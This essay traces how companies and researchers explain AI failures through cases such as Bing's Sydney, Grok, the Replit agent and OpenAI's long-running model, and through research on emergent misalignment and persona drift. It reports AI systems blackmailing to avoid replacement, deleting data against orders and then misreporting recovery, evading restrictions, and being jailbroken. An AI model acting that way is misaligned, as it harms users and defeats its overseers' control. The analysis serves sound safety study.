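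In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, its experts needed more than seven hours to find one in a newer model, compared with about ten minutes in a model released six months earlier. So the better safeguards seem to make attacks slower and more expensive, at least on the subjects where developers concentrate their effort.

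For most of those subjects, the answer is dangerous whoever receives it. Self-harm is harder to filter, because the same question can come from a worried parent or from someone in danger, and the evidence of who is asking may be many messages earlier. OpenAI has admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimate the severity of content.

Training can reduce a model's need to work out why a user is asking. OpenAI's safe completions method teaches a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for example, by giving only a general answer. Users then have less to gain by lying about their reasons.

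### Tay: an attack and an oversight

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it began repeating racist and antisemitic remarks and then produced its own. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and, according to Ethics Unwrapped, took Tay offline in less than 16 hours.

Microsoft first blamed users, with a spokesperson attributing Tay's behaviour to a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). The next day, the research executive Peter Lee published Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee still described a coordinated attack, but said it had exploited a vulnerability. He also said that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. Both statements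 described what people would now call a jailbreak, though neither used the word.

Microsoft changed its explanation within a day, but it had already taken Tay offline. It couldn't ban the people it blamed, because another company owned Twitter, so it deleted tweets and switched Tay off. Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent, so the repair was still Microsoft's job even though its explanation began with users.

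On the day of Lee's post, Durusau (2016) asked in *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?* whether the fault lay deeper in Tay's design, because Tay understood nothing it was told. If so, a filter against that attack would have left Tay open to the next one. The headlines collected in O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* also differ over who was at fault. The Washington Post reported that trolls corrupted the bot, while The New York Times reported that Microsoft built a bot to learn from users and it soon turned racist.

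Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined how companies responded to failures recorded in a large incident database. When a company commented only because a journalist or regulator had asked, it often blamed a third party or the user. The two Tay statements fit that pattern, since the one that blamed users alone was a reply to a reporter. Richards and her colleagues count Lee's post admitting responsibility among the few official responses in the database, but they found that companies did not explain in such posts what they had learned or would do differently.

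### Raine v. OpenAI: misuse and weakening safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. The same day, OpenAI wrote in a post about people in crisis that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, the user isn't trying to get round the safeguards. ChatGPT correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later it gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

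In a court filing of 25 November, OpenAI's lawyers attributed the harm, at least partly, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in NBC News' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025). The company's terms forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its safety measures. The lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to circumvent its guardrails.

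The passages that NBC News quotes describe a jailbreak, though they use the word "misuse" instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* summarises the argument as saying that Adam intentionally worked around the safety filters. In the filing, OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused his death and pointed to risk factors that, by Adam's account, were present years before he used it.

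His parents attribute the same conversations to OpenAI's design choices. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's guidelines originally told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, the company allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, according to the complaint, it removed suicide and self-harm from its category of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead, while ChatGPT still refused requests for the text of copyrighted books.

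The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested how to get past its safeguards before Adam did so. If a court accepts this, it will be hard to attribute the circumvention to him alone. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but OpenAI never stopped a conversation. On this account, detection wasn't the main problem either, because a more accurate filter would have made little difference if nothing happened when it flagged a message. However, the complaint also alleges that the system gave the last image he uploaded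 a risk score of zero.

OpenAI disputes this account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the original complaint had used selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and it gave the full transcripts to the court under seal. It also said in its filing that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release.

The complaint uses OpenAI's own figures to question that testing. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when the company tested it with single questions, but 73.5% when it later tested the model on conversations with several turns. The two tests used different material, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Still, a perfect score on single questions is weak evidence of how the model will respond to someone who talks to it for hours a day.

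The legal outcome may depend heavily on the word "unforeseeable". A manufacturer in California generally has to allow for misuse that it could reasonably foresee, so proving that a user broke the rules isn't enough to excuse a defective product. The August post makes it harder for OpenAI to call a breakdown in a long conversation unforeseeable. But OpenAI published it four months after Adam's death and wrote only that it had learned of the problem "over time". The family reads that as an admission that the company already knew, but the post doesn't establish this.

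The two explanations are compatible, since a person can deliberately get past a safeguard that has already weakened. They point to different repairs, though, and nearly everything OpenAI announced fits the August explanation better than the November one:

- In August 2025 it said it was adjusting its classifiers' thresholds and strengthening its safeguards in long conversations.
- In September it introduced parental controls, which can notify parents about their teenager's safety.
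- In October it reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it had updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. By its own measure, this cut the responses that fell short by 65% to 80%.
- In February 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.
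- In May, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it announced updates for recognising risk that emerges gradually.

Training staff probably made the changes to the model and a product team probably built the parental controls, but both are inferences from the type of repair. Several of these repairs came before the lawyers wrote "misuse", so the word can't have determined them. OpenAI described the failure one way in court and another way to the public, and its engineers worked on the problem as described to the public. The lawsuit may have had more influence than either description. OpenAI wrote in August that it had planned to wait for its next major update before saying more, but that recent cases had made it important to share more sooner.

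A judge has since grouped Raine with similar suits as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The title matches the family's theory of what went wrong, but it is an administrative heading and does not determine who was at fault. By 1 December 2026 the group included 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general had separately sued OpenAI in October.

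A single account can attribute a failure to both the user and the system. The OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) concerns Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, UK. Its AI-written summary says that he bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and that the system's failure to withhold harmful information contributed directly to his death.

### Grok's image edits: was there a barrier to break?

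In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the edited images publicly in reply.

The first response focused on users. On 3 January 2026, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Six days later, X restricted image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned an AI feature for making unlawful images into "a premium service".

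Musk offered a more technical explanation on 14 January. He wrote that Grok makes images only when users request them and refuses to make anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company would then fix the bug immediately. X announced the same day that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to everyone, including subscribers.

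Regulators directed their questions at the companies. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X, partly to establish whether it had assessed the risks before significantly changing its service. On 26 January the European Commission began examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network. Both investigations concern X's decision to release a feature, which it made before any user typed a request.

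Hacking was probably a poor description of most of these edits. Many users had asked in plain words for what they wanted and received it, without having to breach any barrier. X's remedy also suggests that hacking wasn't the main problem, because the company withdrew a whole category of edits from everyone. If a few people had found a trick, it could have blocked the trick and banned them instead. Product staff probably made the change, although the announcement didn't identify a team.

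Musk's warning to users wasn't unreasonable in itself. Someone who asks for a sexualised picture of a real child deserves punishment, however easily the software produces it. But whether X should have offered the edit is a separate question.

### When the adversary is real

Anthropic had a clearer case for the label in its November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In mid-September it had detected hackers who it believed with high confidence were working for the Chinese state. They used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and wrote that the attackers had jailbroken Claude by deceiving it about what it was doing.

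Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also expanded its detection systems and developed better classifiers. The bans suggest that trust and safety staff were involved, while the organisations that had lost data needed their own security teams.

The remedy fits the label in this case, but the facts of the attack explain both. If Anthropic had called the same events misalignment, it would still have needed to close the accounts, because the intrusions were under way and retraining a model takes much longer than closing an account. Adversaries also adapt, so even if a retrained model resisted the deception that worked in September, the same group could return in October with another.

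The best argument for keeping a separate word for deliberate abuse is that some harm comes from a particular person who will go on causing it until someone stops them. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first heard of the situation, and a judge then ordered the company to keep it locked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Changing the model could not have protected her as quickly as suspending his account.

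Even so, the hackers needed a model they could deceive and a tool that would carry out long chains of actions with little supervision, and Anthropic could work on both. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes hindered the hackers by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. It called this hallucination and considered it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Critics of the label have the most reason to object when the company's only evidence of bad intent is that the user got past a safeguard. Breaking the terms of use doesn't show that the user wanted the harm, that the safeguard was adequate or that a ban would prevent the same failure from happening again. In the bleach case, even if the retailer closed the customer's account, the next person with a mouldy bathroom might get the same advice.

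## Misalignment: a research term applied to public products

People who call a failure misalignment rather than a jailbreak blame the model's training instead of the user. Researchers were using the word "misalignment" long before the public had chatbots, mostly about machines that nobody had built. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published an agenda for aligning superintelligence with human interests. In 2019 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, concerned mainly with advanced future systems, warned that a system trained towards one goal might learn to pursue a different one.

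The word "misalignment" spread to products gradually. In early 2022 OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, a model it was already selling, wasn't aligned with its users because it had learned to continue text from the internet instead of following instructions. In its example, a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it produced a useless but harmless list of similar requests. A year later Hubinger applied "misaligned" to a Microsoft chatbot that was threatening people, and by July 2026 OpenAI was using the word for one of its own models that had evaded controls.

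All of these failures can come from training, but they need different fixes. GPT-3 had to be trained to follow instructions, but that fix is little help to a developer whose model already follows instructions well and still threatens people. A company can use the label "misalignment" to decide roughly where to look for the cause, but not what to change.

### Two laboratory findings

Two findings that spread the term "misalignment" after 2023 came from experiments, not incidents. In a study published in Nature in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on computer code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote such code, but according to Nature Asia, the retrained model wrote it more than 80% of the time, as the researchers had trained it to do.

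They then asked it questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. In some answers to philosophical questions, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training on bad examples had produced bad behaviour far outside their subject.

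The researchers found the same effect in other models, including one from Alibaba Cloud. According to Nature Asia, they suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that kind of behaviour in others, though how it spreads remains unclear.

The effect is also inconsistent, since about four in five of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They found that a model's internal activations on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A developer may therefore have to change the training data, which takes longer than adjusting a setting.

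Suppose the developer in the bleach case had trained its model on a builders' forum full of jokes about safety notices. The model might then give reckless advice about medicines or ladders too, and an engineer who searched the training data for "bleach" might find nothing. The finding gives alignment researchers good reason to ask for such cases. It doesn't show that any particular public failure happened this way, because Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples themselves.

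In agentic misalignment tests published in June 2025, Anthropic gave models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model could read that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The tests showed that models could behave like this under pressure, but did not measure how often they would do so in real use.

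Security specialists have since tried to fit such behaviour into their own categories. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that lists of threats organised by type of attack misclassify alignment failure, because it has no outside attacker. The survey proposes calling it an "agentic insider threat", comparing the agent to an employee who has learned a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals and passes every security check. This name makes the failure look like work for a security team, which already has procedures for insiders, such as limiting what each person can access.

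The survey also says that no test before release can detect such a threat, but this is true only because it defines the agent as one that behaves well in tests. Real models are less consistent, and some will fail a test that resembles their later work closely enough, which is why developers keep writing new tests.

### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine, internally codenamed Sydney. Users soon posted screenshots of hostile replies, and Hubinger collected some of them on 15 February in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. In one, after finding that a user had published its confidential rules, Bing wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you". In another, when a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing, Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and told the user, "You have not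 been a good user".

Hubinger blamed fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and was surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI appeared to have done it. He also offered a hypothesis he called scary, that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. He had seen only screenshots, and said he couldn't be certain that all of them were real.

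Readers of the post disagreed about how broadly to apply the word "misalignment". One guessed that most of what Bing did against Microsoft's wishes was inventing sources. Another replied that this was misalignment too, but that only the hostility was surprising. In the Avatar exchange, Bing both got the year wrong and took a hostile tone.

Microsoft published its own explanation the same day, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that departed from its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that the second problem took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't encounter it.

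Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, used language closer to a third label, hallucination, when he discussed the model's conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose. He said that users who teased the model "down a hallucinatory path" would move it further from reality (Fortune, 2023). Roose admitted that he had pushed the system out of its comfort zone. Scott's comment attributed the failure partly to the user, partly to the length of the chat and partly to the model's tendency to make things up.

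Two days after its first explanation, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was limiting conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, and users to 50 turns a day. It said most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. According to *Sydney (Microsoft)*, an encyclopaedia article, the company also made the program end the chat when a user asked about its feelings, and changed the program's standing instructions so that it would refuse to discuss its existence or sentience.

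Microsoft didn't say in its posts which team made these changes. A cap on turns is part of the application around the model, so the product team probably added it. Any of several teams could have changed the instructions.

These repairs are consistent with both Microsoft's explanation and Hubinger's, because a badly trained model can behave worse in long chats, and a cap reduces the harm whether or not anyone retrains it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. If so, people involved in the product had heard something like the alignment diagnosis before the public did, but Microsoft's first repair was still a cap.

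Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns a conversation, added a counter and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative tones. By March the limit was ten turns a conversation and 120 a day, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*. Microsoft may have improved the model in the meantime, or it may have decided that occasional bad replies were a smaller problem than short chats.

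### Grok's posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also gave users instructions for breaking into a Minnesota lawyer's house and assaulting him. Over the next five weeks, Elon Musk and xAI gave at least four explanations for the failure.

Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that "Grok was too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please and be manipulated, as Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reported. The headline of Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* described this as an attempt to blame rogue users, but most of the sentence is about Grok. The remark supports both the misalignment and jailbreak labels, though Musk used neither. A model that is too eager to please has learned a bad habit, which is close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment,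 while a model that users can manipulate is open to jailbreaks.

In a later post, quoted by PC Gamer, he blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok. A regression is a change that makes software worse. He still said users had manipulated Grok, but he now attributed the weakness they used to a mistake in xAI's instructions.

xAI gave the fullest account late on Friday, 11 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which of them matters. They traced the behaviour to lines telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the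 post it was answering and to reply like a human. Those lines, xAI said, led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and to repeat the hate speech already in a thread.

This is good evidence for the common-cause explanation, because xAI describes locating the fault by experiment and then repairing it there. xAI also said that no other service using Grok's models was affected, which would be hard to explain if the whole fault lay in the model. Both claims are xAI's own. In the same statement, xAI said it had switched Grok off because of "increased abusive usage", so its explanation still included users' behavior.

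The account may also be incomplete. On 6 July, a day before the accidental update, xAI published new instructions that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, found from public logs that xAI removed that line on the night of 8 July. xAI had written the line on purpose, and wouldn't have needed to remove it so quickly if it thought the old instructions were the only problem.

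On Saturday, hours after xAI's apology, Musk blamed the model itself. He wrote that his team had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to News From The States. A foundation model is the large model produced by the first stage of training, before anyone adds instructions for a particular product. Musk expected xAI's next one, V7, to be much better because the company was choosing its training data far more selectively. Of everything he and xAI said that month, this statement comes closest to a diagnosis of misalignment. In August, however, xAI's head of legal affairs told members of Congress that the posts resulted from "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider.

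Outsiders were more willing to discuss the posts in terms of alignment. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in fields such as AI safety, published a video called *MechaHitler* with a reading list on alignment that included Hubinger's post about Bing. Gizmodo thought the episode marked a turning point in how people think about AI behaviour. Neither had access to the model. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read passed on a more specific suggestion from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models. Walls suspected that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before announcing it, because Grok had been answering as if it were Musk and users noticed the same habit in Grok 4. If he was right, the model had changed as well as its instructions.

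The announced repairs were these:

- xAI switched off Grok's replies on X and began deleting the posts. It also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that evening.
- It removed the line about politically incorrect claims the same night.
- It deleted the old instructions, restructured the surrounding code and tested the result on simulated copies of the threads that had set Grok off.
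- It added monitoring and checks before release, and published the new system prompt.
- On 15 July it changed the prompts again, this time for Grok 4. Willison (2025) traced one of the new lines to a problem in which Grok gave its surname as Hitler. The line told Grok not to rely on the web or X for facts about its own identity.

None of these is a new training run, and the change to the training data that Musk promised was for a later model. The 15 July change suggests that the prompts were still doing work that better training might have done, since Grok needed a written reminder of who it was. (Researchers later explained both Sydney and Grok as changes of character.)

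### Replit's coding agent

Later that month, headlines described another AI system as "rogue". Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to make no more changes. It deleted his live database anyway and then told him he couldn't restore the data, which turned out to be false.

Calling the agent "rogue" makes it sound like a disobedient employee. Researchers could reasonably call the deletion misalignment, because the user had forbidden it, and the claim about restoring the data a hallucination. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible, so his remedies were to separate the development database from the live one automatically, make projects easier to restore, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change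 the code. These are changes to the product, so product engineers probably made them.

Replit didn't need to decide what was wrong with the agent before separating the databases. Even a perfectly obedient agent will sometimes misread a command, and the separation protects the customer from those mistakes too. The same is true of revoking the shopping assistant's login in the earlier example.

### OpenAI's long-running model

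*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, describes "misaligned actions" by one of the company's own models. The model, built to work alone for long periods, had got around technical restrictions to finish its tasks during limited use by OpenAI staff. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it to a limited group. The trade press kept the company's wording, and Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) referred to "safety and alignment failures".

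OpenAI made four kinds of changes before restoring access. It wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It trained the model further, partly because its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and found that a model that retained them better stayed aligned for longer. It built a monitor that follows the whole task, instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user. It also made the model's past actions easier for users to see.

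Only the second of these measures changes what the model has learned. OpenAI named no teams, but alignment or other training staff presumably did the further training, while the monitor resembles systems that trust and safety and security teams already run. Even when a company itself calls a failure "misalignment", much of the repair happens outside the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but thought the repairs avoided the main problem. He believed the model's goals were overriding its instructions, and doubted that it had simply forgotten them. In his view, a monitor that catches more attempts doesn't reduce the model's tendency to make them. He accepted monitoring as one layer of protection, but not as a long-term answer, because he expected models to get better at avoiding it.

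OpenAI's evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. When the company replayed a small number of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, it caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. But the replay tested the monitoring, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often the model still attempted such actions. The company also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access, which is encouraging, though a few weeks of limited use is a short trial.

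### Labels or speed?

In all these cases, the companies started with something they could change quickly. Another example is from May 2025, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. It stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

| Case | Company's explanation | First repair | How soon | Training change announced |
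|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Long chats confuse the model; it copies users' tone | Cap on turns | About ten days after launch | No |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to the prompt | Probably a corrected prompt | A few hours | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | Compliance with users, then old instructions, then the foundation model, then "a bug" | Replies switched off | 16 hours after the update | Yes, for the next foundation model |
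| Replit, July 2025 | The deletion should not have been possible | Separate databases | Days | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Misaligned actions | Access paused | Not stated | Yes |

In these cases, the label did not determine the first repair. OpenAI called its problem "misalignment", which would suggest starting with training, but it began by pausing access. xAI did much the same with Grok in July, while it was still blaming something else. xAI's immediate repairs also stayed the same when its explanation changed. It edited prompts when it attributed the problem to Grok's compliance with users, again when it attributed the problem to old instructions, and once more on 15 July, three days after Musk had said the trouble was in the foundation model.

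The most likely reason is speed. An edit to a system prompt can take effect with the next reply. To change what a model has learned, a developer has to collect examples, train on them and check that nothing else has got worse. Emergent misalignment is a reason to make that check broad, because the experiments show that a narrow change can affect behaviour outside its target. They used bad examples, so they don't show that a hurried attempt to train in good behaviour would backfire.

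Musk's Saturday post fits this reading best. By his account, the team spent several hours trying to fix the problem by changing the prompt, and concluded only after that failed that the problem lay deeper. They attempted the one repair they could make that day before they had diagnosed the problem.

Speed explains less about what happens after the first week. OpenAI later trained its model further, and Musk promised more selective training data for xAI's next one. Both had attributed at least part of the problem to the model, but only OpenAI called its model misaligned, so the diagnosis seems to have mattered more than the label. xAI's later letter to Congress called the problem a bug, but this is weak evidence either way because a lawyer writing to members of Congress has an incentive to describe a problem as resolved.

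Microsoft and OpenAI are a better comparison because both thought length was part of the problem. Microsoft said that long chats confused its model and limited them to five turns. OpenAI found that its models lost track of their instructions during long tasks, and trained one to remember them. The companies used different labels, but their products also differed. Most people searching for a cinema or a recipe finish within five turns, so the limit did Microsoft little harm, but it would make a model designed to work alone for days useless.

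## Persona drift: old incidents explained as changes of character

Microsoft and OpenAI both found that their models behaved worse as a conversation or task grew longer. Li, Liu and colleagues measured one form of this problem in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They gave two copies of a model different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. To check one copy at any point, they replaced its partner's message with a test question and had a short program score the answer. Across 200 conversations, the openly available Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's.

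Li and colleagues called this "instruction drift", although they named their code "persona_drift". They suspected the cause was attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it writes the next one. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt fell sharply each time the speaker changed. The drift and the fall in attention happened together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. To reduce the drift, they tried repeating the system prompt before every user message, and they also tried their own method, which increases the model's attention to the prompt.

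"Persona drift" now has two meanings. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) it still means a departure from a role that someone assigned to the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) it means a departure from the personality that the provider gave the model, as it does in Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis. The difference affects who can fix the failure. If the chatbot in the bleach case lost track of the retailer's instruction to give safety notices, the retailer can repeat the instruction in every message. If the model left the character it learned in training, the developer may have to keep it in that character.

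### How the Assistant Axis works

Lu and colleagues located the trained character by comparing it with others. For each of their 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, they used five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer really took on the role, and the researchers dropped roles with too few convincing answers. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector (a list of numbers) for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers as an assistant. The axis is the difference:

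*v* = average activation as the assistant − average of the role vectors

As a check, the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction was close to *v* and ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants. The assistant was near one end. When the researchers pushed two models that had not yet had assistant training along this direction, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. Assistant training therefore seems to build the assistant partly out of helpful human characters that the model had already learned from earlier training text.

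Lu and colleagues measured drift by tracking each reply's position on the axis. They used 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects, with other models playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding and writing, but all three moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just asked, although "drift" suggests a slow slide. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. An ordinary request can therefore bring the model back. In one test, the researchers used a jailbreak to turn Qwen 3 32B into a broker of inside information, then asked it ordinary questions about investing. It returned to the assistant's range and refused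 a request about a fake passport in half of the runs.

This makes persona drift a weaker explanation of the bleach answer than it first seemed. The customer asked a practical question, which should have moved the chatbot back towards the assistant persona even after the talk of divorce. But she asked for her uncle's voice, and requests for a particular voice also moved the models away from that persona.

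Leaving the assistant character isn't always harmful. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen one of many roles, then asked it a harmful question in the next message. The further its first reply was from the assistant character, the more often its second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant seems to indicate that the trained safeguards have weakened, and the new character seems to determine what the model does when they have.

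### Activation capping

The proposed remedy, activation capping, changes the activations while the model is writing. At each chosen layer of the network, it applies this rule:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the current activation, *v* is the axis (scaled to length one), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along the axis and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. The cap is therefore a floor, despite its name. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2*v*, which raises the position to 5.

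Lu and colleagues set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recorded answers, roughly the assistant's own average. They applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary of the work). The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some.

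Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave them working about 26% to 35% of the time. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold that gave the best results on these same tests, so capping may do a little worse on new ones. Anthropic's filter did better in its own test, though that test used different attacks and a different model.

Capping may be more useful when nobody is attacking the model. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously and no longer encouraged the delusion. But the evidence for this benefit is a handful of case studies. The researchers also replayed a fixed set of user messages, so they couldn't see how a person would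 have responded to the more cautious answers.

In *Many Are My Names* (2026), researchers later used a similar axis, but only as a measuring scale, because they didn't regard it as the one true direction for the assistant. None of Lu and colleagues' three models was among the most capable of its time. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations and found substantial drift in some of them after long coding sessions, although coding had kept Lu and colleagues' smaller models in character over 15 turns. The researchers mostly gave the models transcripts produced by another model, so they didn't establish that all 23 would drift during their own work.

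*ContextEcho* found a much simpler remedy: a written reminder of the assistant role moved every model back towards it. Compressing the earlier conversation into a summary didn't reliably help. A product team can add a reminder without changing the model, whereas capping requires access to the activations. The retailer in the bleach case therefore couldn't use capping on a rented model, but could on an open model run on its own computers.

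No company appears to have announced that it uses activation capping in a product. Lu and colleagues describe putting it into production as an open challenge. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for examining models' internals, offer a public demo where visitors can chat with a capped and an uncapped model.

### Sydney and Grok under a new name

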